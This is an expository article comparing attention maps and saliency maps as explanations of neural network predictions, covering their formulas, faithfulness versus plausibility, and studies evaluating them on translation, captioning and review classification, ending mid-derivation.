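# Attention maps and saliency maps as explanations of neural network predictions

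## What attention maps and saliency maps are

Attention maps and saliency maps are heatmaps laid over a neural network's input, usually the words of a text or the pixels of an image. People read both as showing which parts of the input led the network to its prediction. An attention map shows attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that the network computes and uses to mix information from several positions. The network needs these weights to make its prediction. A saliency map shows scores that researchers calculate with a separate procedure to estimate how much each part of the input affected one chosen output. Calculating these scores does not change the prediction.

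Attention maps and saliency maps are easy to confuse. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of the weaknesses of the transformer (the architecture of today's large language models), attributes the confusion to an intuitive assumption that attention weights can stand in for the importance of inputs. Attention supplies one number per word, which is the format an explanation based on input importance needs, but Bastings and Filippova (2020) call this match a coincidence in *The elephant in the interpretability room*.

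### Attention weights

A language network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. A vision transformer does the same with an image, using square patches as tokens. The network then keeps a vector for each position, called the hidden state, which each layer recomputes. Attention is the step in which the hidden state at one position is updated using the hidden states at other positions.

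Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built this step into a translation network. The systems they wanted to improve on squeezed the whole source sentence into a single vector of fixed length. Theirs kept a hidden state for every source word and took a fresh weighted sum of them before producing each word of the translation. Bastings and Filippova write the weights as

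$$e_i = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\tanh(W_h\mathbf{h}_i + W_q\mathbf{q}), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp e_i}{\sum_k \exp e_k}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, and $\mathbf{q}$ is the query, a vector representing what the network is currently working on (in translation, the state of the output sentence so far). Training sets the matrices $W_h$ and $W_q$ and the vector $\mathbf{v}$. The left-hand formula gives each position a raw score. The right-hand formula is the softmax function, which makes every score positive and divides each by the total, so the weights add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then passes on the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i \mathbf{h}_i$. This method is called additive attention because of the addition inside the tanh.

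The transformer uses a different score. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, multiply each hidden state by learned matrices to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query and the key serve only for matching, since the dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives the score. The value vector is the content that a position supplies to the sum. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, scaled dot-product attention is

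$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each row of the softmax output holds the weights for one receiving position. $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues divided them by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

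The value vectors matter to anyone who reads attention weights as an explanation, because each position contributes its weight multiplied by its value. Suppose that three positions have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and that their values, simplified to single numbers, are 0.1, 3 and −4. Their contributions are about 0.07, 0.72 and −0.36. The position with two thirds of the attention adds almost nothing, while the position with the least attention noticeably lowers the sum. An attention map of this step would show only the weights.

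A transformer also has many such steps. Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices. The encoder of the original transformer, the half that reads the input, had six layers with eight heads each, so a single sentence produced 48 tables of weights. A published attention map of a transformer therefore comes from one of these tables or an average of several. For image classifiers, people often use the row for the class token, an extra token that has no image patch behind it and whose final hidden state feeds the classifier. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanation methods, lists class tokens, patch tokens, heads and residual connections among the routes that evidence takes through a vision transformer. A residual connection adds a layer's input directly to its output,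 so some information bypasses the layer's attention weights.

A position in a high layer represents more than one word. Even in the recurrent network of Bahdanau and colleagues, which reads its sentence word by word in both directions, each hidden state holds information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around its own. A deep transformer mixes information across positions again at every layer. According to *In Transformer We Trust?*, the attention weights become more diffuse with depth and harder to trace back to particular tokens. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices across layers, is one attempt to undo the mixing.

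### Saliency methods

A saliency method needs a trained network, an input $\mathbf{x}$ and a chosen output $c$, for which the network computes a score $f_c(\mathbf{x})$. In an image classifier $c$ might be the class "husky". One of the earliest methods for deep networks takes the gradient, that is, the derivative of the score with respect to each input:

$$\frac{\partial f_c(\mathbf{x})}{\partial x_i}$$

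This is the rate at which the score would change if input $i$ changed slightly. One forward pass (running the network from input to output) and one backward pass (working the derivatives back from output to input) give this rate for every input. Many saliency maps drop the sign and plot only the magnitude (*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, 2026). In text, each token is a vector of inputs, so its gradient is also a vector. Bastings and Filippova use the length of this gradient as the token's saliency score.

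Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the input's actual value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f_c(\mathbf{x})}{\partial x_i}$$

For a token this becomes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding.

Both formulas can fail where the network's response has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a one-input function, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. It rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 0.993 at $x=1$, and since there is only one input, that input is responsible for the entire rise. Yet the gradient at $x=1$ is only 0.034, and so is gradient times input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan made this kind of case a test in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017): if changing one input changes the prediction, that input must get a score other than zero. A plain gradient breaks the rule wherever the function is flat. Their own method, integrated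 gradients, needs a baseline $\mathbf{x}'$, an input that stands for absence, such as a black image or a row of zeros:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(\mathbf{x}' + t(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In the levelled-off example it yields 0.993, the full rise. The scores of all inputs add up to $f_c(\mathbf{x}) - f_c(\mathbf{x}')$. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, each with its own forward and backward pass.

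Occlusion does without derivatives. It blanks one input, runs the network again and records the difference:

$$f_c(\mathbf{x}) - f_c(\mathbf{x}_{[x_i=0]})$$

On images, people usually cover a patch of pixels at a time, and the size of the patch affects the result. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, tried grey squares of several sizes on one photograph, and the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. Bastings and Filippova mention a more awkward problem: an input with a part removed may resemble nothing in the training data. The score can then drop because the input is unusual, regardless of how much the missing part mattered. The same doubt applies to removal tests, in which a researcher deletes or masks the inputs that a map ranks highest and measures the change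 in the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, until all the relevance has reached the input. Different kinds of layer need different rules, so LRP requires a specially written backward pass. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero.

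Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids of activations called feature maps. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the last set of feature maps and averages it over each map to get one weight per map. Then it adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero, and enlarges the resulting coarse grid to the size of the image.

LIME treats the network as a black box. It turns off random parts of the input, records the network's output for each altered version, and fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the saliency scores.

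These methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Some of that disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for a person's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, measure sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change for a small change in each input. They are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. Suppose the person puts \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The final capital is \$115,000, of which \$105,000 comes from the first and \$10,000 from the second. (The paper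 prints the second contribution as \$1,000, a slip that does not fit its own total.) These amounts are contributions, meaning shares of the actual output, and the first investment's contribution is larger even though its gradient is smaller.

Plain gradients measure sensitivity, while gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion estimate contribution, which can be negative when an input counts against the chosen output. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes a regression experiment in which plain gradients gave every feature with a linear effect a score of about one in each case, regardless of how much the feature had added to the prediction. They were therefore the wrong method for measuring contribution. Terminology also varies. Bastings and Filippova use "saliency" only for contribution, whereas Christoph Molnar's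 textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven names for this family of methods, including both "sensitivity map" and "feature contribution".

An attention weight is the share of one position in one weighted sum. Its effect on the prediction depends on the value vector at that position and on everything the network computes afterwards, so the weight alone does not measure how sensitive the output is to that position or how much the position contributes to it.

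Contribution scores assign one number to each word, so they cannot record that two words matter only in combination, as "not" and "good" do. Ancona and colleagues formalized this limit by asking whether the scores of any group of inputs add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. They proved that, for the methods they studied, this holds for groups of every size only if the network behaves like a linear formula.

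### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model actually reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their worst case, a judge consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and believes its explanation because it sounds reasonable, even though the program reached its prediction in some other way.

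User studies cannot settle whether a map is faithful. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system's heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though every map would misrepresent the model's reasoning.

In an example from Molnar's chapter, a network labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35 percent, and Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. This implausible map might misrepresent a sensible prediction, or it might be faithful to a network that relied on the wrong part of the picture. There is no known correct explanation to check it against.

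An attention map accurately records the attention weights, but that doesn't make it a faithful explanation of the output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore object to calling attention "inherently interpretable". They think this claim needs the same tests as any other explanation method. They also expect every method to fail on some input, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful at all.

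### Which output, compared with what

A saliency map means little unless we know which output it is about. The notation in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reflects this by treating a map as a function of both the input and a class. An attention map in an ordinary classifier is a function of the input only, because the network computes its attention weights before any class score. The map is therefore the same for "husky" and "shih-tzu". Similarly, in translation, the attention weights for the next word depend on the network's state just before it produces that word, so the map is the same for every candidate word.

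Elisha and colleagues sort the questions people bring to a saliency map along two axes. The first is whether the question is pointwise, about one class by itself ("Why husky?"), or contrastive, naming an alternative ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The second is how broad the class is, since "Why dog?" concerns a whole group. The answer depends on the question, because fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be useless for telling a dog from a cat. For one photograph of a sports car, they draw three Grad-CAM maps: why a sports car, why a sports car and not a convertible, and why a sports car and not any other car. Gradient-based methods need little extra work to produce a contrastive map, because they can differentiate the difference between two class scores instead of a single score.

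Existing removal tests mostly address the pointwise question, so Elisha and colleagues wrote new tests. In their test for two classes, they black out the most salient pixels in steps of 10 percent and track the gap between the two probabilities. They ran ten saliency methods on four image classifiers and concluded that groups are easier to explain than single classes. That conclusion is less well supported than the taxonomy, because it compares scores from different formulas.

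The baseline is also a comparison, but a less visible one. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, although the model and the prediction are the same. If a heatmap is published without its baseline, the reader has to guess which comparison the colours refer to.

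Ease of computation is seldom a reason to choose one kind of map over the other. The network already computes attention weights when it makes a prediction, and a gradient needs only one more pass through the network and, as Bastings and Filippova point out, about one line of code.

| | Attention map | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the numbers | The network computes them while it predicts | A separate procedure calculates them from the trained network |
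| Dependence on the class | Usually none: the same weights for every class | A new map for each class, or for each pair of classes |
| Sign | Never negative; the weights in one sum add up to 1 | Positive or negative, unless the method drops the sign (gradient magnitude, Grad-CAM) |
| What a number refers to | A position inside a layer, whose hidden state may mix many inputs | An input word or pixel; for Grad-CAM, a region of the last feature maps |
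| Part of the computation covered | One head in one layer | The whole path from input to chosen output; for Grad-CAM, only the part after the last feature maps |
| Cost | One forward pass, which the prediction needs anyway | Gradient and LRP: one forward and one backward pass. Integrated gradients: 20 to 300 of each. Occlusion: one forward pass per input, plus one. LIME: one forward pass per random sample |

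## Translation and captioning models, where attention weights were first read as explanations

People first read attention weights as explanations in machine translation. Older statistical translation systems had a separate step, word alignment, that matched each word of the translation to the source word it came from. Bahdanau and colleagues wanted a network that would learn to align and translate at the same time. They suggested reading an attention weight as the probability that a word of the translation comes from a particular source word. A table of these weights is then a soft alignment, which can spread a French word's weight over several English words.

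They plotted four of these tables as greyscale grids, with the English sentence along one side and the French translation along the other. Each cell was shaded from black (a weight of 0) to white (a weight of 1). They picked one sentence themselves and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no words unknown to the network. They believed a grid showed which positions in the English sentence mattered more when the network produced a given French word.

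Most of the bright cells lie on the diagonal, since English and French put most words in the same order. The exceptions made the plots persuasive. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the bright cells ran backwards through the English phrase, from "Area" to "Economic" to "European".

Another of their examples is harder to interpret. The network translated "the man" as "l'homme". French has several words for "the", and the right one depends on the noun that follows. Bahdanau and colleagues found weight on both "the" and "man", and they credited this with getting the article right. They may be right, but the hidden state at "the" already carries information about the words around it, so the network could have used information about "man" without putting any weight on that word. Testing their explanation would require changing the weight and seeing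 whether the article changed. The example also shows that a correct translation can depend on a word other than the one being translated, since a human aligner would link "l'" to "the" alone.

### Heatmaps on photographs

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) used the same mechanism to caption photographs. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid, with a vector of 512 numbers at each position. A recurrent network then writes the caption one word at a time. Before each word, it uses its current state to compute a weight for each of the 196 positions. The "soft" version takes the weighted sum of the vectors, as in translation, while the "hard" version draws a single position at random, using the weights as probabilities.

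To show the soft weights, Xu and colleagues enlarged the 14-by-14 grid by a factor of sixteen, blurred it, and laid it over the photograph. The heavily weighted region appears as a bright area, which falls on the frisbee when the network writes "frisbee". They wrote that these alignments matched human intuition very strongly, and that the pictures gave an idea of why the network made mistakes. One of their mistaken captions reads "A woman holding a clock in her hand". In the appendix, which compares the soft and hard versions, the hard version's caption for the same photograph has a donut instead of a clock. A map of weights can show which region the network used for a word, but not what object it recognized there.

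The smooth outlines come from the enlarging and blurring, as the network itself has only 196 weights. Each of the 196 vectors also covers a patch of the photograph that overlaps heavily with its neighbours' patches. Two features of the network's design make the maps still harder to read. The first is a gate, $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that the soft version computes before each word $t$ and multiplies by the whole weighted sum:

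$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}_t = \beta_t \sum_{i=1}^{196} \alpha_{ti}\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $\alpha_{ti}$ is its weight. If $\beta_t$ is close to 0, the image contributes almost nothing to that word. But the weights still add up to 1, so the map looks just as bright. The map therefore cannot show whether the network used the image at all for a word like "of".

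The other feature is a penalty that Xu and colleagues added in training, where $C$ is the number of words in the caption and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{196}\Big(1-\sum_{t=1}^{C}\alpha_{ti}\Big)^2$$

The penalty encourages the network to give equal attention to every part of the image over the course of a caption. A ten-word caption has a total weight of only 10 to spread over 196 positions, so the positions cannot all reach 1, and the penalty is smallest when each gets about 0.05. Xu and colleagues found that the penalty improved the captions, but some of the attention shown on the background may result from it, regardless of what the words required.

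### Why people confuse the two maps

Part of the confusion comes from the term "saliency map". Before anyone applied it to neural network explanations, vision scientists were using it for a map that predicts where a viewer's attention will go. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), for example, computed such a map by scoring how much each spot in an image stands out from its surroundings in colour, brightness and orientation.

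In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) reused the name "saliency map". Their "class saliency map" is the absolute value of the gradient of a class score, with only the largest value across the colour channels kept for each pixel. It does not predict where people look, and the paper cites no vision-science work on saliency. They expected the highlighted pixels to mark where the object was, and entered the maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, although their network had not been trained on object locations. Locating objects was therefore an early use of network saliency maps, and the attention maps of Xu and colleagues appear to do the same.

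Writers on attention used the vocabulary of saliency in turn. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues describe the captioning network as learning "to fix its gaze on salient objects". Some later authors swapped the two names. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) worked with convolutional networks that had no attention layer and defined attention as the gradient with respect to the input. They reasoned that if a small change to a pixel has a large effect on the output, it is logical to assume that the network is "paying attention" to that pixel. They called the result a gradient-based attention map, but it is a saliency map in the sense of Simonyan and colleagues, whom they cite for it. Gomez and Mouchère (2023) did the reverse in their tutorial *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, where an attention layer generates "a saliency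 map (also called an attention map)". They justify the shared name by saying that people can use both kinds of map as visual explanations in the same way, but whether they can is disputed. Because either term can refer to either kind of map, readers have to check how a paper calculated it.

The two maps also share a format, and the model already computes attention weights when it makes a prediction. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) describes reading word alignments directly from attention weights as common practice at the time, for purposes such as analysing errors and guiding human translators.

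Finally, the early pictures matched what people expected. If the attention map highlights the frisbee at the word "frisbee", few readers will ask whether the network would have written the same word with its attention elsewhere. This interpretation of attention has lasted. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) still cites Xu and colleagues for the view that the part of a network that focuses on a segment of the input is often easy to interpret, though it calls this property "appealing (but debatable)".

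### Checking the maps against human word alignments

Translation offers something that most tasks lack, a reference made by people. Bilingual annotators can mark which source word each word of a translation corresponds to, and a researcher can compare a map with their links. The usual measure is the alignment error rate. Annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. If $A$ is the set of links that a method proposes, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the possible links (including the sure ones), then

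$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A\cap S| + |A\cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

A rate of 0 is perfect.

Ding and colleagues used this measure to compare attention with saliency. They trained a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer to translate between English and each of German, French and Romanian, in both directions. The training sets ranged from 0.4 million sentence pairs for Romanian to 1.9 million for German. In the main experiment, they made each network produce the human translation word by word and linked each translated word to the source word with the highest attention or saliency score. They then compared these links with human annotations on a few hundred sentences per language pair. For the transformer's attention map, they averaged the weights over all heads of the last layer.

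Their saliency score is gradient times input, calculated for the probability of the translated word. They also tried this score with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the embeddings, recalculates the scores 30 times, and averages them. To check that noise was not helping by itself, they gave the attention weights the same treatment. These are the error rates, in percent, for translation from German to English:

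| Network | Attention | Attention, with noise | Gradient times input | Gradient times input, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 40.2 | 33.1 | 27.3 |
| Recurrent | 42.8 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 36.4 |

With SmoothGrad, saliency gave more accurate alignments than attention for every network and in all six translation directions. The transformer's error rate of 36.4 percent may be slightly too low, because Ding and colleagues tuned the noise on 30 of the German–English test sentences. Two standard alignment programs, fast-align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent on the same test. The convolutional network had therefore learned alignments about as good as fast-align's, although its attention map did not show them.

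Without SmoothGrad, gradient times input was worse than attention for the recurrent network and far worse for the transformer. Even for the convolutional network, it beat attention in only three of the six directions. Ding and colleagues think that a transformer is so nonlinear that the slope at the exact input is a poor guide to the function even a short distance away. In one sentence, the German "wir" had a very low score for the English "we" without added noise and the highest score with it. But with too much noise, the alignments became almost random.

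The sign of the score mattered too. An older formula by Li and colleagues averages the absolute values of the gradient, so it measures how strongly a word affects the output but not in which direction. This formula gave the German "nur" ("only") a high score for the English word "should", although the human translation had left "nur" out. The signed score was strongly negative, so "nur" counted against "should". With SmoothGrad, the unsigned formula had an error rate of 40.7 percent on the convolutional network, compared with 27.3 percent for the signed one, but on the transformer both had an error rate of 36.4 percent.

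This comparison was somewhat unfair to attention, because attention weights cannot adapt when the experimenter forces an unlikely word on the network, whereas Ding and colleagues calculated the gradient for that word. They also let the networks translate freely and compared the maps with links from an automatic aligner. Attention still did worse, with an error rate of 50.2 percent for the German-to-English transformer, compared with 26.6 percent for smoothed saliency. A more serious doubt is that averaging over heads may hide a head that aligns well. Averaging the weights also ignores the value vectors, and researchers later obtained better alignments from attention by taking the lengths of those vectors into account.

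The figures also vary with how the text is split into units. In 2017, Ghader and Monz found that a recurrent network's attention aligned words about as well as GIZA++. Ding and colleagues found a much larger gap, and they attribute most of the difference to splitting words into pieces, which Ghader and Monz avoided.

A concentrated attention map was not necessarily accurate. Ding and colleagues found that the transformer's attention was slightly more concentrated than the recurrent network's and clearly more concentrated than the convolutional network's. Yet the transformer's attention had the highest error rate of the three, with its weight often concentrated on the wrong word.

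All these error rates measure plausibility. Human alignments record which words a bilingual person considers translations of each other, but a network may use other words too, as with "l'homme". It may also predict a word from the part of the translation it has already produced, as a person could guess the last word of "the United States of". A faithful map would then give the matching source word little credit, and the alignment test might well count this as an error.

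Ding and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether an alignment error arose because the network had not learned the link between words, because the saliency method had failed to recover it, or because the correct link was ambiguous. They advised against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods and suggested a task with a clear answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) concluded that attention weights in translation transformers fail to align words but largely explain the models' predictions.

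### Maps as hints for a student translator

Researchers can evaluate a map without human alignments by testing whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, published in March 2026, uses a second network instead of a person. The researchers calculated maps from a trained teacher network and fed them into the attention layers of an untrained student network, which then learned to translate from 220,000 sentence pairs. If a map captures how the teacher connects the source with the translation, it should help the student. Zagoruyko and Komodakis had earlier used a teacher and student for images, training a small network to imitate a larger one's maps.

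The researchers compared eight methods, using two teachers: Marian-MT, with 74 million parameters, and the multilingual mBART, with 610 million. One method uses the attention weights, averaged over all layers and heads. Another, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the representations at other positions change. The other six use gradients or related backward calculations. They include layer gradient times activation, which is gradient times input applied to the last encoder layer instead of the embeddings. The table gives the students' BLEU scores for translation into English. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how much a translation's words and phrases overlap with those of a reference translation. In these runs, the researchers multiplied the student's raw attention scores by the map, which worked better than adding the two, averaging them or replacing the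 scores with the map.

| Map given to the student | Marian-MT, German | Marian-MT, French | Marian-MT, Arabic | mBART, German | mBART, French | mBART, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Layer gradient times activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
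| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| Gradient magnitude | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 54.5 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 37.5 | 53.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 32.7 | 48.3 |

Attention and Value Zeroing are the top two methods in every column, followed by layer gradient times activation, and GradientSHAP is always last. The order of the methods in between varies by language. Value Zeroing does better than attention with mBART, whose attention map has high values on the last source token for almost every translated word. Random maps and maps with a plain diagonal pattern lowered the students' scores, so the gains depend on what the maps contain.

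Ding and colleagues found saliency better than attention, but they used a different version of saliency, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The 2026 study reduced each token's gradient scores to the length of a vector, which discards the sign, and it did not use SmoothGrad with plain gradient times input. Keeping the sign and using SmoothGrad had both helped Ding and colleagues.

The ranking is also weak evidence about faithfulness. The researchers calculated each map from the source sentence and its finished translation, and the student received the map at test time as well. The map therefore carried hints about the sentence the student had to produce, so the scores in the table don't measure ordinary translation ability. The researchers acknowledge this and use the scores only to rank the methods.

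Oddly, the gains came from feeding the maps into the student's encoder, where source words attend to other source words, even though the maps relate source words to translated words. In the cross-attention layers, which do connect source and translation, the same maps rarely helped and often did harm. With Marian-MT's attention map, the German–English score fell from 25.8 to 16.9 when the researchers added the map there, and to 15.7 when they replaced the student's own attention scores with it. They mainly suspect that the student departs from the expected wording as it generates the translation, so the fixed map no longer fits the words it has produced.

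In a further experiment, the researchers trained another transformer to reproduce each method's maps from the source and the translation. How well it recovered the three highest-ranked source words for each translated word correlated with how much the method had helped the student (0.88 to 0.97). Attention maps were the easiest to reproduce, perhaps because the transformer was imitating another transformer's weights. The ranking of methods may therefore favour attention because its maps are easy for a transformer to reproduce, whether or not they account for the teacher's output.

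In another version of the study, aimed at faithfulness, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translations instead of human ones. Attention and Value Zeroing again gave the highest scores. From German to English, attention raised the score from 54.6 to 75.4. This version at least concerns the teacher's behaviour, but it keeps the same hints and the same advantage for attention-like maps.

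### One text or two

A more direct approach is to change the attention weights and see whether the output changes. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) did this in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* for three kinds of task: those with one input text, such as deciding whether a film review is positive; those with two, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or answering a question about a passage; and translation. They suspected that attention functions differently when there is only one text.

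Their reason is that additive attention scores each position using a query, and their review classifier has nothing to supply one. In their question-answering networks the query comes from the other text, and in translation it comes from the state of the translation so far, so a word's weight changes with the query. In the review classifier, the score depends only on the hidden state and on parameters that are the same for every review. Vashishth and colleagues compare this to a gate that lets some kinds of word through more than others. In the review "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", the highest weights went to "great", "too" and "bad", which express positive or negative feeling regardless of the review's overall verdict.

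They then replaced the learned weights with equal ones, either throughout training and testing or only at test time. In another run, they shuffled the learned weights at test time. The table shows the change in accuracy, or in BLEU for translation.

| Task | Score with learned weights | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only | Shuffled weights in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
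| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

On average, a network trained with equal weights lost about half its score on the tasks with two texts, and also in translation. With one text, it lost almost nothing. (The paper gives an average relative loss of 0.1 percent for these tasks. Its own figures work out at about 0.6 percent, which does not affect the conclusion.)

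Part of the contrast comes from how Vashishth and colleagues built the networks. In their networks for two texts, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first text's hidden states, so the second text can influence the answer only through the attention weights. With equal weights, a network judging whether one sentence follows from another has no access to one of the two. Accuracy on that task fell to 33.9 percent, about what guessing among the three possible answers would give. The large losses therefore prove that these networks need attention, but not that the word with the highest weight contributed most to a particular answer. In translation, equal weights still pass on an average of the whole source sentence, much like the single vector that Bahdanau and colleagues had set out to replace. A translation network trained with equal weights kept two thirds of its score.

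The small losses with one text need similar caution. A classifier trained with equal weights is a different network, which has learned to manage without attention, so its good performance is little evidence about a network that learned to use its weights. The columns for changes made only in testing are more relevant to a network of the second kind. In those columns the review classifiers lost between 5 and 8 points, so they too relied somewhat on attention.

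The distinction between inputs of one text and two also does not carry over to transformers. Each position in a transformer supplies its own query, so an attention weight depends on a pair of positions even when the input is a single text, and the comparison with a gate no longer applies. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in a fine-tuned transformer, BERT, accuracy fell substantially on single texts as well as on pairs.

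They also asked people to judge the maps. Annotators saw 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, mixed together, and decided whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the maps were plausible in both tasks: annotators found the words relevant in 84 percent of the film reviews and in 98.5 percent of the examples from bAbI, a set of simple questions about short texts. Shuffling the weights made most of the maps meaningless in both tasks, but it reduced accuracy much more on bAbI, from 98 to 24 percent, than on the reviews, from 91 to 84 percent.

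## A one-layer transformer in which both maps can be written as formulas

In a small enough network, both kinds of map can be written as formulas in the network's parameters. These formulas show exactly where the maps differ, whereas the translation studies had to compare finished maps. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived such formulas for a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The transformer has a single layer of attention with several heads, followed by a linear layer.

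### The network

Each word in a review, at position $t$, has an embedding $\mathbf{e}_t$, the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for its position. The learned matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ turn this embedding into a key $\mathbf{k}_t$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_t$. Only the class token's query, $\mathbf{q}$, matters for the verdict. With one head, the network computes

$$z_t = \frac{\mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{k}_t}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp z_t}{\sum_s \exp z_s}, \qquad f(x) = \sum_t \alpha_t u_t, \quad\text{where } u_t = W_\ell \mathbf{v}_t$$

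Here $z_t$ is the raw attention score, often called the attention logit, $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight. The final linear layer, $W_\ell$, is a single row of numbers that converts a value vector into one number, the projected value $u_t$. The projected value is positive if the word's content counts towards a positive classification and negative if it counts against one. The network classifies the review as positive if $f(x)$ is above zero. With several heads, it computes such a sum for each head and averages the results.

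The class token is the same in every review, so $\mathbf{q}$ is too, and a word's raw score depends only on the word and its position. Vashishth and colleagues compared the attention in their review classifier to a gate, and the comparison also fits this transformer. The softmax turns the raw scores into weights that sum to one, so one word can gain weight only if others lose it, and the output is a weighted average of the projected values.

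### Two routes from a word to the score

A small change in a word's embedding changes both its value and its key. Lopardo and colleagues worked out the resulting gradient. For one head it is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t} f(x) = \alpha_t\, W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top} \;+\; \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_\ell\Big(\mathbf{v}_t - \sum_s \alpha_s \mathbf{v}_s\Big)\, W_k^{\top}\mathbf{q}$$

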